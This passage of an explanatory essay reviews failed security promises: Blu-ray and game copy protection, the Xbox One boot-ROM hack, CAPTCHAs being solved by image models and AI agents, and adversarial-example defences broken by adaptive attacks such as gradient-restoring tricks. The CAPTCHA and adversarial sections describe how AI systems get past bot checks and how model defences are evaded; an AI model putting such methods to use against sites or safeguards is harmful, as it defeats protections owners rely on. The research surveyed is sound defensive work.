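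AACS's administrators blacklisted the leaked keys and issued new ones. On 18 May 2007, Felten's research centre, Princeton's CITP, reported in *AACS Updated, Broken Again* that the updated system had been broken too. News sites reported that attackers had taken the replacement key from a preview disc a week before the new discs reached the shops. The centre had predicted a "gradual meltdown", because blacklisting is useful only if publishers can do it soon after each leak.

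Suppose publishers need thirteen weeks to get a new key onto discs, and attackers need three weeks to find the next one. New releases are then safe for three weeks in every sixteen, and even those can be copied once the three weeks end. Attackers also learned to publish the keys to individual films without revealing which player had leaked them. According to Sound & Vision's *Blu-ray Hacked*, members of the Doom9 forum routinely posted such keys.

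Faster repairs would not have stopped people from breaking copy protection. Microsoft could update its music and video protection online, and in September 2006 it patched the system against a program called FairUse4WM and sued the program's anonymous developers. They promptly released a version that defeated the patch.

BD+ was a further layer of copy protection, used only on Blu-ray. Each protected disc carried a small program that ran inside the player, checked for tampering and repaired damage that the publisher had deliberately put into the film's data. Audioholics reports early claims that BD+ was impenetrable, and a later, weaker claim that it would hold for at least ten years.

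That figure came from a July 2007 forecast by Richard Doherty, an outside analyst at the Envisioneering Group. Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* quotes him, through a forum post about a magazine, as saying that BD+ "won't likely be breached for 10 years". The headline left out "likely". Doherty reportedly added that a breach would affect only one film and one player.

The first BD+ discs appeared in October 2007. SlySoft, which sold copying software, soon said it had found a way to break the protection and was refining it, according to TechRadar's *'Unbreakable' BD+ Blu-ray protection cracked*. In March 2008, SlySoft released a working product that worked on many films.

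Publishers responded by putting new programs on new discs. SlySoft's tool failed on these until its programmers caught up, and the contest was still going on in July 2009, when Slashdot ran the headline *BD+ Resealed Once Again* (2009). BD+ could therefore partly recover from a break, as CSS could not after DeCSS, and each new program delayed copying by weeks or months. But publishers could not protect discs they had already sold. A studio that earned much of a film's revenue soon after release may have found the delay worth paying for, although it fell far short of ten years of safety.

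### Denuvo and the first weeks of sales

Game publishers openly pay to delay piracy. Denuvo, an Austrian company now owned by Irdeto, introduced its protection for PC games in 2014. The software makes a game's code hard to alter, to stop people from removing the licence checks of shops such as Steam. It worked so well at first that players and journalists called it uncrackable. In January 2016 the leader of 3DM, a Chinese cracking group, feared that there would be no free games left within two years.

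She was wrong, as Doherty had been. Crackers broke the protection on several Denuvo games that year, and in January 2017 they broke *Resident Evil 7*'s in five days. Denuvo's marketing director, Thomas Goebl, told Eurogamer that the company had always described its product as hard to crack, not uncrackable. The claim that it was uncrackable seems to have come mostly from other people, and Denuvo readily gave it up. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) describes the product as a first line of defence, most valuable in the early weeks when publishers make most of their sales.

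In 2024 the economist William Volckmann estimated how much revenue a game keeps by delaying a crack. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he studied 86 games that used Denuvo on Steam between 2014 and 2022. Some were cracked within days and others lasted for months, so he could compare their revenue. A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue, and one after six weeks cost about 5%. If the protection lasted twelve weeks, the loss was close to zero.

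Volckmann found that crackers did not break expensive or well-reviewed games any faster, according to heise online's *Games*. This matters because the comparison would be misleading if they went after the most popular games first. His lack of sales figures is a more serious weakness, because he had to infer revenue from Steam reviews and player counts. All 86 games used Denuvo, so the comparison cannot measure how many customers stayed away because they disliked it. He concluded that publishers had little reason to keep the protection for more than three months. Capcom, for example, has removed it from many of its older PC games.

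At the end of 2025, games protected by Denuvo stopped being safe from piracy even in the first weeks after release. Until then, crackers had mostly worked through a game's code to remove the protection. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) describes a new bypass that leaves Denuvo in place, intercepts its security checks and returns the responses needed to pass them. TechSpot reported that people had bypassed the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours of release. According to DSOGaming, a bypass for *Pragmata* appeared in April 2026, before the game's release. Removing the protection completely still took longer. Outlook Respawn reported that the first game of 2026 to be fully cracked took a cracker called voices38 just over a month.

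The bypass counts as a break because Denuvo has to protect games against customers who control their own computers. Using it is risky, because pirates must give a stranger's software access to the deepest level of the operating system. Some players refuse, so publishers may lose less than Volckmann's 20%, but his data end in 2022 and cannot show whether they do.

Irdeto promised a countermeasure, and in September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 over 26 games. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that the group behind many of the bypasses disbanded after a member expressed concern about legal action. But Denuvo has failed to identify voices38. Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, reports that Reddit refused to give information and that Discord and Steam's owner had nothing useful. Voices38 had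 deleted one Steam account on the day the court approved the requests for information, and was still releasing cracks in late November.

### The Xbox One's twelve years

According to the darknet argument, somebody will always break the protection, and Microsoft's Xbox One is the hardest case for it. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), one of the console's security engineers, noted that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, and said that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had ended the trend by lasting almost six years. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because hackers had been running pirated games on it since 2018. The Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013, had no comparable public break until 2026.

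Microsoft treated the console's owner as the attacker. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports that the designers trusted only the processor chip, because an owner could replace or imitate any other part. Games stayed encrypted in the console's working memory. The designers wanted a hack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, but did not try to stop attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on chip-analysis equipment. 3mdeb adds that Chen described a group that had broken the console's security by buying several consoles and scraping a chip away layer by layer. If so, the console was broken privately years before the first public break.

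The designers also planned for recovery from a successful attack. According to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), they signed each layer of software separately and tied it to changing keys, so that breaking one version would not open later updates. In 2024, two researchers released Collateral Damage, an attack on the part of the console that runs apps. It did not allow piracy, and Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app that the attack used.

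In early 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM, the first code the console runs, by disturbing the chip's voltage at two precise moments during start-up. The first disturbance switched off a memory protection, and the second made the chip run his code. Each worked about 1% of the time, so both succeeded in about one in 10,000 attempts, and finding the right timing took millions of trials, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles because the boot ROM is built into the chip and cannot be updated. But the attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use.

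The design was good, but it may not fully explain why the protection lasted twelve years. Owners could turn on an official developer mode and run their own programs, which removed one legitimate reason to attack the console. Most of its games were also available on PCs, often in better quality, and the PC versions were easier to pirate.

Journalists called the console "unhackable", which proved false. Microsoft has still met its narrower aim of making a hack cost more than $600, since Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments and spend a great deal of time. TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody will develop an add-on chip to perform the attack automatically, and a cheap one would defeat that aim too.

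### Promises with a limit

Every absolute claim about these products failed, and the claims that held up were about time or cost. But a claim with a stated limit could also fail, as Doherty's did by more than nine years. He made his forecast before any disc using the system was on sale, whereas a publisher who expected Denuvo to last a few weeks could check how long it had lasted in dozens of earlier games. Even that record was a poor guide to 2026, because the attackers had changed their method. Rivest's estimate for RSA-129 had failed for the same reason.

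Estimates of how much work an attack takes also depend on the attackers' tools, and AI is reducing some of that work. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that hackers used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to help unlock the Switch 2, sixteen months after its release. In September 2026 an easily available hack let owners of many PlayStation 5 consoles play games without paying. Sony has responded with a series of updates, which owners must install to play online. *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) predicts that the contest will go on indefinitely unless something changes, because people who cannot program can now get AI to write the code.

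Software companies have found a more lasting answer, which is to keep part of the program on their own servers, where customers cannot take it apart. Anderson suggested in 2008 that selling software as an online service might be the ultimate copy protection, and in 2020 he reported that the industry had moved to that model. Films cannot be protected this way because the whole picture has to reach the viewer's screen. Biddle and colleagues noted in 2002 that a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to copy films from cable or satellite television.

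## CAPTCHAs and the claim to tell people from machines, 2000 to 2026

### A test built on an unsolved problem

Online services have a different problem, because anyone on the internet can write a bot (an automated program) that sends them thousands of requests. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes an early case, a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a bot that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT answered with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Bots were also signing up for thousands of free email accounts a minute.

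In 2000, Carnegie Mellon researchers proposed that websites give visitors a task that people can do but programs can't. They called this kind of test a CAPTCHA, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Yahoo used one of their designs, which required anyone opening an email account to type a distorted word.

Nobody can prove that no program will ever pass such a test, because the human brain, which von Ahn and colleagues regarded as a program, passes it. They settled for the kind of assurance that cryptographers have. A CAPTCHA would depend on the difficulty of a particular AI problem, just as RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring. Their formal definition requires that a stated share of people pass the test with at least a stated probability. It also requires that any program that passes more often than some lower rate can be used to solve an AI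 problem that no current program can solve and that researchers agree is hard.

The designers expected to gain whether or not anyone broke the test. If nobody did, websites could tell people from bots, and if somebody did, that person would have solved a useful problem in AI. The designers never said that the test would last, and they noted that many AI researchers expected to solve every hard AI problem eventually. A late break would do limited harm, because a new bot can't vote in a poll that has already closed.

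They also applied Kerckhoffs's principle strictly. The program that sets the test should be public, and only the random numbers behind each puzzle may be secret. A test that drew its questions from a secret book would not count as a CAPTCHA, because an attacker who got the book could pass without any advance in AI.

RSA's users can choose longer numbers when factoring improves, but the closest a website can come with a CAPTCHA is to set more puzzles. A program that solves 10% of them will solve two in a row only 1% of the time. But people make mistakes too, so the test has to allow some errors, and the number of puzzles it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between people's success rate and the program's. If the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 8, a website needs about a hundred times as many puzzles to separate the two equally well. Once programs do better than people,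 extra puzzles only increase the programs' advantage.

### Distorted words

Attackers had beaten Yahoo's test before this theory appeared in print. *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, by Mori and Malik, describes a program that passed the test 92% of the time and lists press reports about the work from November and December 2002. A harder design asked for three words from one cluttered image. Mori and Malik reported in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003) that the program passed this version 33% of the time, and a bot can try again when it fails.

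This break fitted well with the argument that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not it is broken. The program used general methods for recognising objects, and the same ideas had helped to find people in photographs and to match handwritten digits.

Designers made the words harder to read, and attackers kept up. In 2008 researchers published an attack on the versions that Microsoft and Yahoo were using. In 2011 Elie Bursztein and colleagues surveyed text CAPTCHAs on popular websites and found most of them vulnerable to automated attack. NuCaptcha set its letters moving in a video and advertised "the most secure and usable captcha". Researchers broke it in 2012 and proposed a replacement, but others later read up to 89.2% of the replacement's words by exploiting a regularity in how it drew its letters. That attack did little to advance AI. The either-way argument had left out the possibility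 that someone would get past the test without solving the AI problem behind it.

### Hiring people to pass the test

The simplest way to get a bot past a CAPTCHA is to pay a person to solve it. The bot sends the puzzle to a "CAPTCHA farm", which *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) describes as a sweatshop-like operation where people solve puzzles for money, and then submits the answer. The test has worked in a narrow sense, because a person solved the puzzle, but it has still let the bot in.

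Marti Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade in 2010 and found services charging as little as $1 per thousand solutions. That price is more useful to a website owner than any pass rate. At a tenth of a cent per solution, a CAPTCHA deters someone who expects to earn half that from each fake account, but not a ticket tout who expects to make $50 on a resale. Testers of AI safeguards have also begun to report what a break costs.

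The price of hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs also limits what a better puzzle can achieve. A vendor can make the test harder for machines, but ordinary visitors must still be able to pass it quickly, which means hired solvers can too.

For a long time, solving CAPTCHAs with AI cost more than hiring people to do it. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reports that Halligan, a 2025 system that relied on a commercial AI model, solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types at 2.4 cents each, or $24 per thousand. The prices come from different years and puzzles, but the difference is large enough to suggest that someone who only wanted to get past a CAPTCHA would have hired people.

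### Pictures and a checkbox

In 2014 Google reported that its own software could read the hardest distorted text in its CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, with more than 99% accuracy. That year it introduced a version with a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". Visitors Google trusts pass with one click. Others have to complete a further task, such as picking out every picture that contains a fire hydrant. Searles and colleagues cite a count of 15.2 million websites with CAPTCHAs, 97.3% of which used reCAPTCHA.

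Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues showed in 2016 that a program could solve 70.78% of the picture puzzles, in about 19 seconds each. The checkbox was even easier to pass. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) reports 52,000 to 59,000 checkbox attempts a day from a single internet address, all successful.

To find out how people compare, Searles and colleagues had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten types, using the real services instead of imitations. In the main study of 1,000 people, half knew that they were there to solve CAPTCHAs, and the other half thought they were testing forms for opening accounts. The researchers then looked up the fastest published attack on each type. *Dazed & Confused* repeats the results for reCAPTCHA:

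| reCAPTCHA test | People: time | People: accuracy | Bots: time | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox | 3.1–4.9 seconds | 85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| Pictures | 16–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |

The comparison was indirect, because the bots' figures came from other researchers' experiments, some of them years old. The human participants were also limited to those willing to finish a study full of CAPTCHAs. Even so, people no longer had the advantage over bots that the 2003 definition depends on.

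*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported solving 100% of the picture tests, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. Much of the apparent jump comes from a change in what the researchers counted. The 2016 figure was the share of single puzzles solved, but in 2024 the bot succeeded if Google let it through, however many puzzles that took. The bot's image classifier chose the right label only 82.4% of the time.

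The 100% figure also depends on the test conditions. Plesner and colleagues ran 50 to 100 trials in each setting, all on Google's demonstration page. In one early setting, the bot got through about 20 times and then kept getting puzzles until the researchers stopped at around 200. In the final setting, it never failed. It needed 2.7 puzzles on average, compared with 3.5 for a human volunteer, a difference that could be due to chance.

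Sivakorn returned to the question in 2026 with Gottlieb, in a larger test that covered live websites as well as demonstration pages. They used only free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop, so each attempt cost almost nothing. The models solved 58% of one kind of picture puzzle and 43.5% of the other, under a strict standard that allowed no wrong squares. Yet the bot got through in 463 of 500 sessions (92.6%), because Google accepts some answers that this standard rejects and offers another puzzle after a failure. It typically needed three puzzles and just under a minute.

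Developers had built these models to match pictures with words in general, without training them on CAPTCHAs, and the ability to beat reCAPTCHA was a by-product. The designers of 2003 had hoped that attackers would advance AI by breaking their tests. Instead, the tests broke because AI had advanced for other reasons. Defenders who watched only the attackers would have had little warning.

### AI agents

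The newest programs to attempt CAPTCHAs are AI agents, general-purpose models that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best agents solved only about 40% of Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 20 types of puzzle that researchers released in 2025. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, early 2026) found that leading models solved one of the collection's picture puzzles every time and a harder logic puzzle 80% to 90% of the time.

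Liu and colleagues then designed 27 kinds of puzzle involving shadows, reflections, motion and moving jigsaws. People solved them 98.8% of the time and the best agent 5.9%. They argue that attacks on these puzzles would be prohibitively expensive, and running the most successful model did cost $3,122. But a cheaper model solved 3.2% of the puzzles for a total of $6.50, or about 40 cents per puzzle solved. People took 31 seconds on average, so a hired solver paid $2 an hour could solve one for less than two cents.

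The 5.9% also comes from a static test. Liu and colleagues kept only the kinds of puzzle that an existing model had failed in a trial, then tested similar models that had no special practice. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on the 20 older puzzle types, which raised its success rate from 11.4% to 71.7%, compared with 94.1% for people. Before training, the model failed mainly because it seldom got as far as submitting an answer, rather than because it couldn't see the puzzles properly. It scored at most 0.5% on the 16 types that required it to press a "submit" button. Some of the agents' failures on the newer puzzles look similar, such as pressing "submit" before moving any pieces of a jigsaw. Since a program can produce and mark most of the new puzzles, an attacker who obtained it would have unlimited training material.

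Solvers can adapt when vendors change their puzzles. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study of a system that learns from each puzzle it encounters and solves 85.4% of puzzles across 16 categories. In a simulated year, the CAPTCHA's operator altered the images every month to defeat the system, which recovered each time.

General agents still get stuck on CAPTCHAs. In September 2026 Anthropic published a transcript in which one of its most capable Claude models had to pick the odd shape out of a set. According to an account reproduced in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model went over the same images repeatedly until the puzzle expired. One transcript can't give a failure rate, but it shows that a CAPTCHA can stop an agent that nobody has prepared for it. People who attack websites for profit have good reason to prepare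 their agents.

### From a puzzle to a hidden score

Google had begun to rely less on puzzles well before these results. Even in the checkbox version, a visitor's browsing history affected how many puzzles they had to solve. When Plesner and colleagues gave their bot the history of a real person, the average fell from 8.4 to 2.7. The third version of reCAPTCHA, released in 2018, shows no puzzles. It analyses how a visitor behaves and gives the website a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human). Each website decides how high a score to require.

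Anyone could refute the 2003 claim that "programs can't read these words" by writing a program that reads them. But a score is a statement about probability, so one bot with a high score doesn't refute it, just as one wet day doesn't refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. To check the scores, an outsider would need records of thousands of visits, showing which visitors were human, what score each received and which ones the website turned away. Google and its customers hold those records. Researchers can send their own bots, but the scores depend on each browser's past, and Google can change the system at any time.

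A vendor can fairly reply that publishing the rules would show bot writers what to imitate, and that a score is easier to repair than a puzzle because the vendor can revise it overnight. But the 2003 definition excludes such a system because its security depends on secret code and data. The verdict "never properly tested" comes closest to fitting the claim that the score separates people from bots.

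Researchers have tried to imitate this kind of check. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues) tested eight AI models on ten types of puzzle, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90%. On eight of the types, it also checked whether the clicks and drags looked like a genuine attempt to work out the answer. With that check added, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the highest score was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues) reported 80% on a closely related test, using a newer model and software to guide it. The same software raised Gemini 3.1 Pro to 76.7%. Checking behaviour made the test much harder, but in the laboratory most of that advantage was gone within four months. Real vendors have more data about their visitors than these experiments simulated, so their checks may hold up better.

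Hidden scores have another weakness. Some real people get low scores, and a website that blocked them would lose customers, so many sites give low-scoring visitors a picture puzzle instead. As Sivakorn and Gottlieb point out, a bot that fails the behaviour check then gets a test it can usually pass.

### What a passable test is still worth

Liu and colleagues call even a 50% pass rate for machines a critical failure, because one success may be enough to reach sensitive data. They are right about sites where a single intruder can do serious damage, but those sites should not rely on a CAPTCHA anyway. The case for keeping CAPTCHAs is that they slow mass abuse. Without one, a simple script can open accounts as fast as the server will answer. If half of all attempts fail, an attacker needs two attempts per account on average, and the minute or so that a bot spends on each session limits how many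 accounts one machine can open. Google's system also stopped one of Plesner's bots after about 20 successes, which would seriously hinder an attacker who needed 20,000.

Much of the burden of CAPTCHAs falls on honest visitors. A 20-second puzzle takes about eight cents' worth of time from someone whose time is worth $15 an hour, roughly 80 times what a paid solver charged in 2010. In experiments by Searles and colleagues, between 18% and 45% of participants gave up after seeing the first CAPTCHA, depending on the payment and on what they thought the task was. Those who believed they were opening accounts were more than twice as likely to give up as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. A shop might lose a smaller share of its customers, since people may be more patient when they want to buy something than when they are earning a small fee. It can measure its own losses and compare them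 with the abuse that the test prevents.

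## Defences against adversarial examples, 2015 to 2024

The image-recognition programs that learned to pass CAPTCHAs can themselves be fooled. In 2013 two groups of researchers reported that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) printed two photographs of a car that look alike, but a network classified one as a cat. They worried that such changes could make a driverless car fail to recognise the vehicle in front of it.

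Researchers published dozens of defences. Their claims are easier to check than an advertiser's because the papers usually gave percentages and a threat model, and often included the code. When other researchers tested the defences, many of the percentages fell sharply.

### The worst change within a limit

Most of these experiments use two collections of small pictures. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

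The threat model sets a limit, ε, on how much the attacker may change a picture. A classifier f is robust on a picture x with correct label y only if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε. Its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which it is robust. Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single colour value, ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ of 8/255, which lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

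Nobody can try all the allowed changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 settings, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ combinations. Testers therefore run an attack, which searches for a change that fools the classifier, and count the pictures on which it fails. If the attack succeeds on 400 pictures out of 1,000, robust accuracy is at most 60%. It could be zero, because a better attack might also succeed on the other 600. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that attacks can give only an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof.

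Most defences have only an upper bound on their robust accuracy, obtained by attacking them, but one MNIST classifier also has a proven lower bound. Its designers proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked it and reduced the measured figure to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those two numbers.

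Attackers usually search for adversarial examples by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the correct answer. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers this probability, recalculates the gradient and repeats, trimming the total change whenever it exceeds ε. PGD works well when the gradient is informative, but many defences made the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples.

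### Defensive distillation

In November 2015 Papernot and colleagues reported that a new defence, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of an attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on an MNIST network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on a CIFAR-10 network.

The method trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from ordinary labels and then gives a probability for each class, for example a 60% chance that a badly written digit is a 7 and 40% that it is a 1. The second learns from these probabilities instead of the labels. In training, both networks divide their raw score for each class by a number T, the "temperature", before converting the scores into probabilities. The second network is then put into use with T set to 1.

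The designers expected the second network to respond more smoothly to small changes, and their measurements seemed to confirm this. The attack on MNIST succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24.67% of the time at T = 5, and almost never at T = 100. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, while accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by less than 1.4 percentage points.

But the test was static, because nobody had redesigned the attack for distillation. The researchers took 100 pictures from each collection and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, using an attack that some of them had developed earlier against undefended networks.

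Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke defensive distillation eight months after it was proposed. An existing attack, with three small modifications, succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST pictures and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gave no sign that distillation helped.

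### A gradient that rounds to zero

A simple example shows why the original attack had failed. Suppose a classifier looks only at a picture's brightness, x, on a scale from 0 to 1. It answers "cat" if x is above 0.4 and "dog" if x is below. It computes a score d = 40(x − 0.4) and converts it into a probability of "cat", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A picture with x = 0.5 has a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98. The gradient, the rate at which p changes with x, is about 0.7 there. Because it is positive, the attacker knows that darkening the picture lowers p, and the answer becomes "dog" once x falls below 0.4.

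Multiplying the score by 100 gives the same picture a score of 400, and p then differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The gradient is less than 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An attack that follows the gradient now has no direction to move in, and a tester who relied on it would report that the classifier had resisted. But the answer still changes at 0.4, and an attacker who divides the score by 100 gets the gradient of 0.7 back.

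Distillation did much the same thing by accident. Training divided the network's scores by T, so the network learned to produce scores about T times larger, and it kept producing them after T returned to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the scores at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. One of their three modifications was to divide the scores by T again.

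That same July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped another known attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient. Carlini and Wagner also found that this attack failed on distilled networks, even when they restored the gradient, and they could not explain why. But resisting one more known attack did not answer the objection that new attacks would work. In August, Carlini and Wagner presented three new attacks, one for each measure of size, that succeeded on every picture they tried.

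Distillation made the attacker's job slightly harder. The average ℓ2 change needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature had no measurable effect on the size of the change needed on MNIST, although it had seemed to make the defence much stronger.

### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

Since networks could not classify adversarial examples correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew how its designers had trained it but could not see the trained detector, and one who knew everything about it.

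Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One of the better detectors caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to evade it, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. The detector had learned to recognise examples from existing attacks, and its designers had assumed that all adversarial examples would look like those.

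The next re-evaluation covered papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network without offering a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model, and published their results in February 2018, before the conference opened. They had not chosen weak targets, so the result is a fair measure of what expert reviewers were accepting that year.

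The defences hid their gradients in different ways. "Thermometer encoding" replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Because the row changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient, then tested the resulting picture on the real defence. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, which made any single gradient misleading. Its designers had considered an attack that allowed for many more of the possible resizings, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over random resizings reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

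Athalye and colleagues also object to threat models that limit the attacker's computing time. They argue that a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is reasonable for attacks that take seconds, but a limit on computing time can be meaningful if it is large enough, as it is for ciphers.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists several signs that a gradient is hidden. An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can, a one-step attack beats one with many steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, or accuracy doesn't fall to zero as the permitted change grows. A careful reviewer could have spotted the first sign in the thermometer paper without running any code, because the paper reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access but only 67% against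 adversarial examples made for a different network.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

These criticisms changed how researchers tested their defences. Almost none of those who designed the defences in the 2017 study had tried adaptive attacks on them, but by 2020 nearly everyone proposing a new defence did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of the new defences from leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and reported the results for every one. They got past all thirteen using only techniques that other researchers had already published.

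In many cases the designers had tried an adaptive attack, but it had been built for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each paper and its code to find which part of the defence was stopping the attack. One defence, which combined many networks using error-correcting codes, took the logarithm of an exponential. The two operations cancel mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradient unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed this step, improved the attack further, and reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to under 5%.

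The error-correcting paper had also reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range. Changes of that size can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which would leave the classifier guessing among ten classes, with about 10% accuracy. The attack must therefore have missed changes that would have fooled the classifier. The paper had presented the same results as evidence that the defence did not hide its gradients.

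Another defence claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when 55 pixels were changed, although changing 25 can be enough to make a person read a different digit. A third used so much randomness that it misread the same unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could defeat it by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

The designers of all but one of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 when they re-tested twelve defences for language models.

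### AutoAttack and the public leaderboard

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. Croce and Hein wanted a test that every designer could run without tuning anything. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses random search instead.

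They applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models that did not rely on randomness, 48 scored below their published figures, thirteen of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. The remaining model differed from its published figure by only 0.03 points. All nine results for models that used randomness were also lower than published.

Combining the four attacks matters because a single attack can badly overestimate a defence's robustness. One CIFAR-10 defence, whose designers had claimed 31.4% accuracy under attack, kept 89.48% against one of the four and 0% against another.

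| Defence | Tested by | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" pictures first | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
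| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Adversarial training alone | Croce and Hein | 47.04% | 44.04% |

AutoAttack is a fixed list of attacks, and Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test rather than a final one. It can overstate a defence's robustness, as it did with k-winners-take-all, which deliberately destroys the gradient by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. AutoAttack left one version with 18.5% accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence left a similar version with almost none.

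*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. This makes it hard to publish a figure that a standard attack would quickly refute, but a defence can still rank well if it resists only those four attacks.

### Why adversarial training lasted

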